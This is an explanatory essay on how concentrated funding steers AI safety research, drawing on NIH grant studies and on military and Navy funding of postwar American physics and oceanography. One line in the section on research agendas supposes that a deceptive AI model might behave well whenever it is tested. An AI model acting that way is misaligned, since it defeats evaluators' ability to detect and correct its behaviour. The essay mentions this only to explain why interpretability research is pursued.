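# How Concentrated Funding Has Shaped AI Safety Research

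## AI safety research, its funders, and what counts as influence

AI safety research is meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, including loss of human control over them. It grew from a few private gifts in the 2000s, and a small number of donors and AI companies still pay for most of it. Their choices affect which problems researchers study. Critics worry that this money shifts the field toward its funders' needs, while defenders answer that a young field needs someone to point out its gaps.

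People in the field disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that it includes any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, so work on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation belongs as fully as work on catastrophes. They also show that researchers and organizations often speak and act as if only catastrophic risks from future systems counted. The definition affects funding, because a funder that gives to "AI safety" has decided what the term covers before it reads any applications. Most of the donors in this history used a narrow definition, so an account of their influence has to use one too.

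### The main agendas

A research agenda is the set of problems and methods that a group or field chooses. Several AI safety agendas belong to alignment, the part of the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend.

Agent foundations is mathematical research on how an idealized agent should decide, learn and hold goals. The examples in *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) include bounded rationality (reasoning with limited time and memory) and embedded agency (agents that are part of the world they reason about).

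In learning from human feedback, people say which of two answers from a model they prefer, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The method is useful because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, people can often judge an answer more easily than they can write one. It works less well on tasks too hard for people to judge, and researchers on "scalable oversight" look for ways to supervise models on those tasks, for instance by having two AI systems debate in front of a human.

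Interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behavior from its internal workings. The approach appeals partly because a deceptive model might behave well whenever somebody tests it.

Evaluations test what an AI system can do or tends to do, especially where this could be dangerous. For example, a tester might check whether a model will explain how to make a toxic chemical. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, lists 34 papers on capability tests, 13 on tests of autonomy and 6 on knowledge of biological and chemical weapons.

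These agendas benefit some sponsors more than others. Training on human feedback also makes a commercial chatbot more pleasant to use, so a company has a reason to fund it apart from safety. Agent foundations research has no comparable commercial use, so its researchers depend on funders who value the theory.

### Who pays, and how concentrated the money is

Individual donors give from their own fortunes, as Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn has long done. Foundations employ staff to choose grants. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. AI companies mostly sponsor research by employing the researchers. Google DeepMind, for example, has in-house teams for interpretability, oversight, loss of control and other areas, according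 to the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. Governments pay for research through research agencies and their own institutes.

Sponsors of AI safety research differ in how much they disclose. A foundation may publish the amount and recipient of a grant, while a company that moves ten employees from one project to another need not publish anything.

Sponsor concentration is the degree to which a field's money comes from few sources. A common measure is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares of all funders:

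H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one funder's share of total funding, written as a fraction. The index is 1 for a single funder and near 0 for many small ones. In a hypothetical field where three funders provide 70, 20 and 10 percent of the money, the index is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, and nearly all of that comes from the largest funder. If the three funders gave equal amounts, the index would be 0.33.

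The index depends on who counts as a separate funder. If the 20 percent funder in the example gets all its money from the 70 percent funder, the real shares are 90 and 10 percent and the index is 0.82. The index for a whole field can also hide a subfield's dependence on one funder. If only the 10 percent funder pays for agent foundations, the field's index is still 0.54, but the index for agent foundations is 1.

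Concentration is also different from influence. A sponsor with 90 percent of the money could back the best proposals regardless of topic, while a sponsor with 5 percent could fund the first work on a subject.

### Three routes from money to topics

The simplest route is selection, or choosing whom to fund, which changes the mix of topics without changing anybody's mind. If a foundation pays an interpretability researcher and turns down a decision theorist, the interpretability researcher carries on and the decision theorist may have to find another job. Tobacco companies used selection deliberately. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which compares the tobacco and technology industries as sponsors of academics, describes how tobacco companies sought out research that might shift the blame for disease from tobacco to other causes. When that was impossible, they moved funds from research on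 the health effects of tobacco to the basic science of cancer.

Redirection means inducing established researchers to change topic. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers estimated what this costs in American medical research, using data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. Scientists can seek NIH money through an open competition, where they can propose almost anything, or by answering a "request for applications", which sets money aside for stated objectives. Answering a request tends to take scientists further from their earlier work. Myers asked how much extra money it takes to get them to move a given distance.

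To measure distance, Myers compared each scientist's past publications with the objectives of each request, using an algorithm that scores two texts as similar when both make heavy use of the same rare topics. The comparison covered roughly 140,000 potential applicants and 20.2 million pairs of a scientist and a request. Scientists applied in about one pair in 1,800. Myers then estimated how the chance of applying rose with similarity and with the amount of funding offered.

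Larger awards attract more competitors, and expecting more competitors discourages scientists from entering, so a simple comparison underestimates how strongly money attracts them. To correct for this, Myers predicted how many others would enter each competition and held that number fixed. Across several versions of the model, this raised the estimated effect of money by roughly 70 to 90 percent.

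Similarity still mattered far more. Moving a scientist's topic by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in expected funding. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a blog post quoting the working paper's abstract, puts that increase at $1 million per year. Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, expresses the same result as an elasticity of about 0.1, meaning that 10 percent more expected funding changes similarity by about 1 percent.

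One standard deviation is a fairly short distance. In one of Myers's illustrations, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A dengue vaccine trial in the same species would be a close next project, and a DNA vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus would be an average one. The scientist would need the fourfold increase to find the second as attractive as the first. Willingness to apply also drops steeply with distance. The American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

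Myers found that scientists who won targeted grants tended to keep working in their new directions, and that these grants led to at least as many publications as open ones. Targeted grants may even recoup their extra cost, because more productive scientists seem to pursue them.

The price will differ in AI safety. Single pieces of biomedical equipment routinely cost more than $100,000, while a theorist has no laboratory to refit. Bargaining power also differs. An NIH scientist who ignores a request for applications can still enter the open competition, so Myers measured the price of moving people who had another possible source of funding. In a field with one large sponsor, a researcher whose topic falls out of favor may have to choose between a new topic and no salary, so much less money might be enough to move them.

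The remaining route is training. When the NIH's budget doubled between 1998 and 2003, Jaffe writes in *Double research funding?*, laboratories expanded and trained more scientists, and new ones opened. Then the growth stopped and inflation cut the budget's real value each year. Jaffe, who supports more money for science, concludes that the surge hurt American life scientists. A sponsor can more easily draw newcomers to its topic because they have no earlier specialty to give up. The switching costs that Myers measured apply later, if they want to leave the specialty they have chosen. A fellowship program that teaches one agenda can therefore keep shaping a field after the fellowships end.

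### Distortion and coordination

Any of these routes can harm or help a field. A shift in research topics is distortion when it follows the sponsor's interests or constraints and leaves the field less able to achieve its own stated aim. It is coordination when it fills gaps, avoids duplication or builds shared resources, and leaves the field better able to achieve that aim.

The standard in both cases is the field's aim, and even good work can be part of a distortion. The cancer biology that tobacco companies funded may have been excellent, but it drew money away from the question of what smoking does to people, which the companies had reason to avoid.

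The NIH's requests for applications look more like coordination. Staff told Myers that they use them to fill "portfolio gaps", areas of science where the agency had no active grants. They also named political pressure. Members of Congress ask for research on particular diseases, in large part because disease advocates lobby for it. Yet earlier research that Myers cites found more lobbying for diseases that impose a heavier burden and offer better scientific opportunities, so a sponsor responding to political pressure can still send money where the field needs it.

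Both definitions also rely on a counterfactual, meaning what researchers would have studied if the sponsor had paid differently or not at all. That research would not necessarily have been ideal. Myers sets out a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which scientists divide their time between a technology that sells today and an alternative that may sell later. A scientist who improves the alternative early may see someone else surpass the work before it makes money. Because scientists care about getting the credit, which makes no difference to society, they put too little effort into the alternative, and the shortfall grows with competition.

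A patient sponsor could correct this. Some apparent defects could also help. The difficulty of changing subjects keeps researchers in unfashionable areas that may turn out to matter, and disagreement about the future spreads researchers across more topics. A dominant sponsor may be patient but replace researchers' many forecasts with its own.

### Three tests

Determining whether funding has distorted the field or coordinated it requires evidence that the money changed anything, and evidence of why the change took the direction it did.

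The timing test is whether the money came before the change. If papers on a topic multiplied before the grants arrived, the funder joined a movement that had already started. Money that came first is only weak evidence of influence, since a funder with good judgment will back topics that were about to grow anyway. Dates can also be misleading, because researchers may respond to an announcement months before the first payment, and their papers may appear long after it.

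The comparison test checks whether the same change occurred where the money did not reach, such as in other countries or among researchers with independent income. If it occurred there at the same time, something other than the money probably caused it. The test is weakest where funding is most concentrated, because few researchers are outside the sponsor's reach, and those few may copy their funded colleagues or write with future grant applications in mind.

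The interest test is whether the sponsor's interest explains the direction of the change better than new evidence does. Interest here includes constraints, such as needing results before a grant ends. The test can only decide cases where interest and evidence would lead research in different directions. In the tobacco case, the evidence gave strong reason to study smoking, but the companies funded research on other subjects. A sponsor that turns to language models just as they become powerful is harder to judge, because a sponsor without such an interest might have done the same.

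A correlation between grants and papers does not by itself pass any of these tests. Suppose a foundation's spending on evaluations and the number of papers on evaluations both rise over five years. The yearly totals may correlate just as well if the grants came a few months after the papers. The figures include no comparison group that went without the money. And a new, more dangerous model could have alarmed both the foundation and the researchers, so that both turned to evaluations without either influencing the other.

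Paper counts are also an imperfect measure of funders' influence. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared descriptions of health projects under European Union and NIH programs with the resulting papers. The programs clearly reshaped the projects but had a more moderate effect on the papers. The study attributes this difference to structural constraints in the production of health knowledge, but the same pattern could appear if applicants described old plans in a funder's new vocabulary. Paper counts also miss early-stage work. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* acknowledges that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", so a funder could cut or increase support for less legible work with little effect on such a list.

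Randomization would avoid most of this. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) presented researchers with a hypothetical grant of random size and duration and asked which two of five changes it would enable them to make. The options included riskier projects and projects less related to their current work. Because the terms were random, the answers could not be explained by the kind of researcher who attracts large grants. Real funders seldom allocate money at random, and the closest historical equivalent is funding that began or ended suddenly for reasons that had little to do with the research.

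## Military funding and American physics after 1945

Military money came to American physics suddenly with the Second World War, for reasons that had little to do with what physicists wanted to find out. Defense agencies paid for nearly all academic physics research in the United States in the early postwar years, but military funding fell sharply around 1970. Historians agree that this money made physics much larger but disagree about whether it also changed what physicists studied.

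### Forman's figures

The dispute goes back to "Behind Quantum Electronics", a 1987 study by the historian Paul Forman. Forman counted the members of the American Physical Society, the papers at its meetings, and research budgets, among other measures of American physics. The historian David Kaiser (2020) focuses on the budgets in a lecture about the study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Money for basic physics research, meaning open-ended work not aimed at a particular device, grew about 25-fold in the 15 years starting just before the war, doubling roughly every three years.

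Defense agencies supplied 96 percent of the funds for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954. Both figures include the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a nominally civilian agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons complex.

The defense share rose even though Congress founded a fully civilian sponsor, the National Science Foundation (NSF), in 1950. The NSF was starting from nothing, and the Korean War began the same year. According to the historian Daniel Kevles, in *Cold war and hot physics* (1990), the war permanently raised federal spending on research and development, most of it by defense agencies. Non-defense funding may well have grown in dollars between 1949 and 1954, but defense funding grew faster, so the non-defense share of a rapidly growing total fell from 4 to 2 percent.

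How concentrated the funding was depends on whether "defense" counts as one funder. If it does, the Herfindahl index for academic physics was about 0.92 in 1949 and 0.96 in 1954. But the AEC, the Navy, the Army and the Air Force each ran their own research programs. If those four had supplied equal parts of defense's 96 percent share in 1949, the index would have been about 0.23. The true figure was probably much higher. The historian Audra Wolfe, in *Defending Cold War Science*, cites estimates that the Office of Naval Research alone supplied more than three-quarters of federal money for scientific research in the late 1940s and early 1950s.

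### The claim that physics turned toward devices

Forman argued that military funding changed the character of physics as well as its size. In his view, it drew physicists away from fundamental questions and toward techniques and devices, while they still thought they were doing basic science. Kaiser (2020), in *Cold War Classroom*, quotes Forman's harshest sentence: "Physicists pretended a fundamental character to their work that it scarcely had."

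His main example was quantum electronics, the field that produced the maser and the laser. An atom with extra energy can release it as light. Invention & Technology's *Amazing Light* traces the physical basis of the laser to 1917, when Einstein showed that passing light can trigger this release. The new light matches the light that triggered it. If more atoms are in the high-energy state than in the low one, a weak beam triggers more light than it loses and grows stronger. A maser does this with microwaves and a laser with visible or infrared light. Nobody built either for decades. Wartime radar work gave physicists microwave equipment and the skill to use it, and the first maser followed in the 1950s.

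Hughes Aircraft, a defense contractor, built the first laser in 1960. *How the military responded to the laser*, published in Physics Today, quotes an assessment that within a couple of years there was "scarcely an Air Force, Army [or] Navy agency" that was not supporting laser work or talking about it. By 1964 the Air Force had found more than 500 research groups studying the laser. The Army gave 23 universities about $2.7 million for optics, with the declared purpose of stimulating "defense oriented research". Some of the work produced devices useful to soldiers, especially rangefinders and guided bombs. High-energy lasers meant as weapons had cost about $1.5 billion by 1980, roughly as much as these more modest devices, and mostly disappointed.

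The historian Stuart Leslie took a view similar to Forman's. The blog essay *Science policy and the Cold War* summarizes his 1993 book on MIT and Stanford, in which he argues that in many disciplines "the military set the paradigm" for postwar science. Leslie compares this with the Victorian period, when steam power and undersea telegraph cables defined the problems that scientists and engineers worked on. The comparison supports his point about who chose the problems, but it less clearly supports a charge of distortion, since work on the telegraph also led Victorian physicists to good questions about electricity.

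### Kevles's reply

Kevles answered that physics had done well under its military patrons. High-energy particle physics, one of the fields furthest from weapons use, flourished alongside quantum electronics and microelectronics. He concluded that physics had diversified and become broadly integrated into the national security system. Physicists also influenced the government that funded them. From 1951 they had access to the White House through a Science Advisory Committee, and they used it to help speed up the missile program.

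Kevles also objected that calling physics distorted assumes it had a natural course from which the military pushed it. He denied that such an undistorted physics had ever existed. Before the war, physicists depended on universities, companies and private foundations, which had their own purposes, and without the Pentagon they would have depended on some other funder.

This argument works well against any claim that physics left its true path, but less well against a comparison between two possible sponsors. Distortion, in the sense used here, requires only that the field had an aim and that other funding would have served it better. Physicists' aim was to discover how nature works at the most basic level.

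Whether military money helped physics depends largely on what it is compared with. Kevles is right that physicists gained in almost every branch if the alternative was the small budget of the 1930s. Some subjects probably lost out compared with what an equally large civilian budget would have given them, so Forman has a case too. The small budget is the more realistic alternative for the early 1950s. Congress had just created a civilian agency and could have given it the money, but chose to spend on defense because of the Korean War and the arms race.

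### Applying the three tests

The timing mostly supports Forman's argument, since military support for physics surged during the war, before the maser and the laser existed. The laser boom is less clear, because many of the programs began only after somebody had built a laser, so the services were reacting to a discovery as well as paying for one. The timing also supports Kevles's argument, since the particle discoveries of the 1950s came out of accelerators that the AEC had already paid for.

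The comparison test is much harder to apply because defense agencies supplied 96 to 98 percent of the money, leaving hardly any American academic physicists outside their influence. Joan Lisa Bromberg's *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) avoids this problem by examining individual careers. Bromberg read the papers of physicists in quantum electronics and quantum optics, the fields that supporters of the distortion thesis treat as their best examples. She found that the same physicists worked on both military devices and fundamental questions. One of them, Marlan Scully, did extensive work on the foundations of physics, and his applied and basic research each contributed to the other.

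Scully worked on both devices and fundamental problems, which rules out the crudest version of the thesis, that a physicist who took up devices had to give up fundamental problems. His example doesn't show how he would have divided his time under another sponsor, and he may not be typical.

The military had an interest in the laser because it wanted rangefinders and better radar. But the laser was also an exciting new scientific instrument, and a civilian sponsor would have had good reason to fund it too. Interest and evidence both favored work on the laser, so this test cannot settle its case.

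The military had no use for most of the new particles, but the AEC's records suggest that the commission funded particle physics to keep physicists equipped and in good morale, rather than out of respect for their scientific judgment. In 1948, Kaiser reports, the commission's scientific advisers said that research needed only one new accelerator of a certain size. The commission built two, to protect the physicists' morale. A 1951 memo set out a calculation of how many accelerators to build, based on the number of nuclear physicists available. At five physicists to a machine, *N* physicists needed *N*/5 accelerators, or about two new ones a year for as long as the international situation stayed roughly the same.

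The AEC was paying to keep a reserve of nuclear physicists, and accelerators kept them busy and content. In 1953, three-quarters of the physicists who had finished doctorates with AEC support took jobs with the AEC. The agency therefore had its own interest in the growth of particle physics, though a quick reading of Kevles might suggest otherwise. But this interest also counts against Forman, because a sponsor that mainly wants trained people can let them choose their own problems.

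The Pentagon eventually decided that it had allowed too much freedom. According to Kaiser, an internal audit in 1969 found that paying students to earn physics doctorates unrelated to defense had been a terrible investment. That finding is hard to reconcile with Forman's view that academic physics had been thoroughly bent to military purposes.

Later historians have mostly moved away from both positions. *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War* (Heyck and Kaiser, 2010) concludes that military money made all kinds of research possible without determining the results. In one military-funded project, for example, researchers interviewed Soviet refugees and concluded that the Soviet system was more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe. This is good evidence that the sponsor did not dictate the answer, but the sponsor could still have chosen the question.

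Wolfe thinks Forman was right that military funding had pervasive effects, and adds that most of the money came with conditions even when the funder was hands-off. She complains that historians who focus on funding end up writing only about the fields the military cared about. This selection is a serious problem when judging how much military funding distorted physics. One would expect the military's influence to be strongest in quantum electronics, so that field cannot represent physics as a whole.

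### Crowded classrooms and the meaning of quantum theory

Kaiser's own research concerns an effect of military funding that the military did not ask for. Quantum theory predicts the results of experiments extremely well, but physicists have never agreed on what it means. It gives only probabilities for the result of a measurement, and it is unclear how a range of possibilities becomes a single result. In the 1930s, American physicists considered such puzzles part of the subject. *Quantum Legacies* (Kaiser, 2020) describes how J. Robert Oppenheimer spent many lectures on them at Berkeley. Examiners at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) asked doctoral students to discuss the nature of observation.

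By the mid-1950s, most of this had disappeared from American teaching. Caltech students kept shared notebooks on their oral exams, and in 1953 one student complained that studying "paradoxes and queer logical points" had been useless because the examiners had asked for standard calculations. Written exams elsewhere changed in the same way.

Kaiser finds evidence against several explanations. The puzzles had not been solved, and physicists outside the United States were still working on them. Wartime projects had not made every physicist too practical for philosophy. Lothar Nordheim, who had directed the physics division at the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory and was about to join the hydrogen bomb project, taught a thoroughly philosophical course at Duke in 1950. Employers' demands were not the reason either, since Kaiser found no correlation between how a department taught quantum theory and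 where its graduates found jobs.

Nordheim had only a dozen students, and Kaiser believes the small class size is what mattered. The number of physics doctorates was growing twice as fast as the number in all fields combined, and graduate courses in quantum theory commonly had 40 to 60 students. A teacher can grade 60 calculations much more easily than 60 essays. Kaiser collected lecture notes from first-year graduate courses of the 1950s and matched them with enrollments. Courses with a philosophical style averaged 12.7 students and devoted 12.8 percent of their material to interpretation, compared with 39.3 students and 2.6 percent for courses with a practical style.

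Kaiser warns against reading too much precision into these numbers. The correlation may also reflect philosophically minded physicists' preference for small departments, though a comparison across countries helps address this problem. Canada and Britain had enrollment patterns and textbooks similar to those in the United States. In Western Europe, where there was little pressure on class sizes, textbooks kept their long philosophical sections.

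The changes after the boom are even stronger evidence. Around 1970, cuts in military and education spending coincided with the end of draft deferments for graduate students, and enrollments collapsed. Stanford's physics department admitted 37 graduate students in 1969 and 18 the next year. By 1972 it had rewritten its general exam so that 40 percent of the problems required short answers or essays, nearly double the earlier proportion. Textbooks changed too. Kaiser and his assistants examined 6,261 homework problems in 33 American textbooks from 1949 to 1979. During the boom, only about a tenth of the problems required a discussion in words, but in some books of the mid-1970s around half did.

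The shortage of teaching time also affected research. In the early 1950s Berkeley let go a young theorist who worked on difficult points in quantum field theory. The department chair had no complaint about his research output or teaching, and thought it too early to say whether the topic was important. But the topic did not divide into suitable thesis projects, and with more than 200 graduate students the department wanted "someone who will be more useful to us".

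A better-known example, the contrast between two quantum theory textbooks, is less reliable because politics may have hurt one of the books as much as class sizes did. Leonard Schiff's textbook introduced the theory's central equation on page 21 and became the standard work. David Bohm's introduced it on page 191, after several chapters on concepts, and never had a second edition in his lifetime. But Bohm had refused to name names to a congressional committee investigating communism, and he lost his job at Princeton and left the country soon after the book came out.

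It is harder to say how far military money was responsible. Defense agencies wanted more physicists and encouraged the growth that filled the classrooms. Congress added to that growth in 1958 with the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion for education in fields it considered useful for defense. Teaching had already changed by the mid-1950s, so the law can only have prolonged the effect.

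Physicists had also lobbied for the law, and so helped create their sponsor's demand for physicists. Supporters of the law claimed that the Soviet Union was graduating two to three times as many engineers and applied scientists as the United States. As Kaiser explains, the Soviet total included agriculture and health but left out physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. A count of the right fields put the two countries roughly level. Isidor Rabi, one of the physicists who advised President Eisenhower, urged him to use the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik as a pretext for closing the supposed gap.

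Whether the change in teaching was a distortion depends on what physicists needed to know. Kaiser insists that it was "anything but a 'dumbing down'". Later editions of Schiff's book set beginning graduate students problems that would have stumped leading physicists ten or twenty years earlier. But students spent less time on what the equations mean. If physics aims to understand nature as well as calculate its behavior, American physics became somewhat worse at understanding it, although the sponsor had no objection to that aim.

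### Private money and the revival of gravity research

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, was one subject the boom had largely missed. It had so few active researchers that Peter Bergmann, a former assistant of Einstein's, joked that to keep up with the field you only had to know what your six best friends were doing. It had also drifted away from the rest of physics. In *Private Patronage and the Renaissance of General Relativity*, Rickles quotes André Mercier's recollection that the subject had become a game played with mathematical problems, and that most of its researchers belonged to mathematical institutions instead of physics laboratories.

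Gravity research got help from people with strange ideas about physics. "The Price of Gravity" (Rickles and Kaiser, 2018) tells the story at length, and *Behind the scenes of the 1957 Chapel Hill Conference* (Rickles, 2021) gives a shorter version. Roger Babson, a wealthy financier, partly blamed gravity for the drowning of two relatives. He set up the Gravity Research Foundation to encourage work on anti-gravity, and it ran an essay competition with a $1,000 prize. Bryce DeWitt, a young physicist who could pursue gravity only as a hobby, wrote his entry in an evening. He met the requirement to discuss anti-gravity by explaining that general relativity rules it out. He added that gravity research was making little progress because nobody paid for it.

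The foundation's vice-president passed the essay on to possible donors. It attracted Agnew Bahnson, who owned an air-conditioning company and hoped to build anti-gravity machines. According to *The Chapel Hill Conference in Context*, Bahnson first wanted to put a research institute at a college in Raleigh because it had a nuclear reactor, which he thought might help with anti-gravity. DeWitt thought Bahnson was a crank and ignored his first approach. The physicist John Wheeler persuaded DeWitt to reconsider, and Bahnson offered DeWitt a post at the University of North Carolina with no teaching or administrative duties.

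The Institute of Field Physics opened in 1955. It stated in its publicity that its work had nothing to do with anti-gravity, while Bahnson continued his own anti-gravity experiments and kept funding the institute. In 1957 the institute held a conference in Chapel Hill that, in Rickles's judgment, settled a long argument over whether gravitational waves are real, started the experimental search for them, and established quantum gravity as a field.

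Rickles believes that without private money, gravity research would have fallen behind by decades. The timing suggests that the money had some influence, since it came before the conference and the growth that followed. A delay of decades is harder to support. Wheeler had already turned to gravity without Bahnson's help, and the conference drew people from 11 nations, so there was already interest in the subject elsewhere. The institute also soon had support from the NSF, the Air Force and the Navy, some of it apparently from officials who hoped for practical applications. Private patrons seem to have made the revival happen sooner and helped researchers reach the larger sponsors. Without them, it might have happened much later, but the evidence does not establish that.

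It was still a clear case of coordination, because the patrons filled a gap the dominant sponsor had left. A small amount of money had a large effect because the field had so little. Babson and Bahnson had bad reasons for giving it, since they wanted something physics could not provide, but the results were good because they let DeWitt decide what to work on.

### What carries over to a field with one main donor

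AI safety has nothing on the scale of military physics. Military physics filled lecture halls across the country, and its effects on teaching came from rapid growth as much as from the sponsor's wishes. A smaller field could have the same problem if newcomers arrive faster than it can find experienced people to train them. Physicists also had more choice than the 98 percent figure suggests, because the military system was large and the services competed. According to Physics Today, the Pentagon's central research agency tried and failed to restrain the separate Army and Air Force laser programs. A physicist turned down by one service might find support in another, an option that a field with one main donor lacks.

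The government classified much military research, so historians who rely on published papers see only the open part of a physicist's work and may overestimate how fundamental the work was as a whole. Navy-funded oceanography has left fuller records. In AI safety, the problem of unpublished work arises mainly with research funded by companies, which can keep it internal.

The largest difference is the sponsor's aim. The military wanted national security and physicists wanted to understand nature, so it makes sense to ask which aim a given project served. A donor who gives money to make AI safe shares the researchers' declared aim. The donor's influence will show up in disputes about which research makes AI safer, where it can be hard to tell a mistaken judgment from a self-interested one. As funders, AI companies are more like the military, because they also have products to sell.

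Of the dangers in this history, a sudden withdrawal of funding applies most directly to AI safety research. In 1963 the American Institute of Physics' placement service had 514 jobs for 449 students seeking work. By 1971 it had 53 jobs for 1,053 students. Those students had chosen physics while the government was still urging people to enter the field, and they had spent years learning skills for which little demand remained.

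## Navy funding and what was learned about the ocean

American physics was already strong when the military began paying for most of it, but American deep-sea oceanography barely existed. Before the Second World War, no American made a living by studying the ocean beyond coastal waters, according to Naomi Oreskes's *Science on a Mission* (2021), a history of how Navy money changed the field. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts had no year-round staff, and the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California had eleven scientific staff. Scripps launched its first expedition in 1940 on a $10,000 grant, and the director begged his scientists not to stay out a day longer than planned.

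Submarine warfare meant the Navy had to learn how sound travels underwater and what the sea floor looks like. The Office of Naval Research (ONR) opened in 1946 and dominated academic oceanography until the 1960s, as its former program officer John Knauss recalls in *The Emergence of the National Science Foundation as a Supporter of Ocean Sciences* (2000). The field was still small in 1958, when the United States spent about $23 million on ocean research, according to Byrne and Dinsmore's *Two Years of Turbulence Leading to a Quarter Century of Cooperation* (2000). About $9 million of that went to basic research, and the federal government supplied $8 million of the basic research money.

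The small size helps explain why this is the best-documented case of a dominant funder. Oreskes could follow most of the important work through three institutions with rich archives: Woods Hole, Scripps and Columbia University's Lamont Geological Observatory. The book has 502 pages of text and 145 of notes, and Prescod-Weinstein (2022), in *Even underwater, money talks*, calls it the "definitive text" on the subject. Jouvenet (2022), in *L'océan sous surveillance*, is mostly convinced but wonders whether so few institutions can support such broad conclusions. The book also covers little of the Navy's own reasoning. Oreskes chose not to seek a security clearance, which would have allowed the military to censor the book.

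Watkins and Ohnesorge (2023), reviewing *Science on a Mission*, group the book's findings into six effects of depending on one funder. Navy funding influenced research priorities, scientists' understanding of the ocean, access to data, the choice of instruments, the policies scientists argued for, and how they later described their own motives.

### Priorities at Woods Hole

In the early 1960s, a group of Woods Hole scientists tried to remove their director, Paul Fye, because they thought he cared too much about the Navy's needs and too little about basic science. The trustees refused to ask for Fye's resignation, and the institution drove the group out. Woods Hole continued to favor work that, in Fye's words, "fit the mission profile".

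The revolt shows that some scientists believed the Navy was steering them, but the projects it stopped are better evidence that it was. Jouvenet quotes Oreskes's finding that the Navy abandoned projects that no longer seemed useful to it, even when scientists insisted on their intellectual value. In these cases, the Navy's needs had changed while the scientific questions remained the same, so the Navy's interest explains the decisions better than new evidence does.

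The Navy's refusal to search for giant squid is a less convincing example. In 1965 the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich proposed looking for them with Alvin, a Navy-funded submersible. According to Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography*, the Navy said no, and nobody captured underwater images of a live giant squid until a Japanese team did in 2004. But every sponsor turns down proposals, and the Navy no longer dominated the field by 1970, so other funders had more than thirty years to pay for a successful search.

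Marine biology as a whole did not depend on the Navy. Knauss believes its main funder from the beginning was the civilian NSF, which gave biology about $10 million of its $19.5 million oceanography budget in 1962. The neglect of marine life was therefore worst in the parts of the field that depended on Navy contracts. Biology did better where another funder supported it, which is some of the best comparative evidence in the case.

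### The thermocline and the deep ocean

The Navy's practical problems also changed how scientists pictured the ocean, in one case with excellent results. Before the war, a destroyer tested an experimental sonar in the warm water off Guantanamo, Cuba. According to TIME's *Science: Ocean Frontier*, the sonar showed targets that weren't there and missed ones that were, so the Navy sent an officer to Woods Hole for help. Sonar can be disrupted by the thermocline, a layer where the temperature drops quickly between the warm surface and the near-freezing water below. Sound bends as it passes through this layer, leaving shadow zones where a submarine can hide.

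American Scientist's *Operational Oceanography* (2022), adapted from a chapter of Oreskes's book, explains how this layer led Henry Stommel of Woods Hole to a theory of deep currents. Other oceanographers had asked why deep water is so cold, but Stommel asked what stops surface heat from gradually spreading down. He proposed that cold water rises slowly throughout the deep ocean and keeps the heat near the surface. New cold water sinks to replace it in only two small regions, the North Atlantic and the Weddell Sea off Antarctica. Because the Earth rotates, the flow between these places has to include strong currents along the western edges of the ocean basins.

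Stommel and two colleagues, Arnold Arons and Alan Faller, tested part of this in a rotating tank 2.1 meters across. They walled off a wedge to represent an ocean, covered it to keep out wind, and let dyed water enter and leave at different points. A current formed along the western edge every time. Stommel and Arons published the mathematics in 1960, and the theory's predictions about real currents proved correct.

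Oreskes argues that the Navy did more than pay for this theory, because its sonar problem drew Stommel's attention to something almost everyone else had ignored. The dates fit, since the thermocline was the first topic Stommel encountered when he joined Woods Hole in 1944. But by then the thermocline was among the best-documented features of the ocean, and few other oceanographers saw what it implied, so the Navy's puzzle still took an unusual scientist to solve. Stommel also helped lead the revolt against Fye, although most of his fame came from Navy-funded work.

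Oceanographers came to think of the ocean as something that sound and submarines pass through, and paid less attention to what lives there. Oreskes also believes they could have made climate change a central subject at any time from the 1950s to the 1970s if the Navy had not had other priorities. The Navy's agenda did not completely exclude the subject. In 1961 Stommel showed that a simple system of connected basins can settle into either of two stable patterns of flow, and suggested that the ocean might jump from one to the other and affect the climate. The paper now has more than 1,000 citations, but the Navy did not build a climate program around it.

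### Secret maps and plate tectonics

Around 1952 Marie Tharp, who drew sea-floor profiles at Lamont, noticed a valley running along the crest of the Mid-Atlantic Ridge. The valley suggested that the sea floor was splitting apart there, as one would expect if continents moved. Tharp and her colleague Bruce Heezen wanted to publish a map, but the Navy classified detailed contour maps of the ocean floor. That was one reason Tharp and Heezen instead drew the floor as it would look from a low-flying plane, according to her memoir, *Marie Tharp's Adventures in Mapping the Seafloor, In Her Own Words* (2020). Other mapmakers blurred classified data so that colleagues without clearance could see the general shape but not the details.

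Oreskes argues that secrecy delayed by decades the theory of plate tectonics, which holds that the Earth's outer layer consists of moving plates. The geologist Harry Hess, who helped found the theory, complained at the time that classification was holding science back. Oreskes also argues that Hess's work in the 1960s was nearly identical to his work in 1938, as though he had seen no new data in between, according to Live Science's *US Navy's Secrecy Likely Stalled Ocean Science Progress for Decades*.

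In a blog post about a 2025 lecture by Oreskes, John Milsom replies that the key data did not exist in the 1930s. Magnetic stripes on the sea floor later became crucial evidence for the theory, but no instrument could detect them before the war. Scientists also needed reliable earthquake records, which they got in the 1960s from a worldwide network set up largely to monitor nuclear tests. Military needs therefore helped speed up part of this research, even though military secrecy also slowed it.

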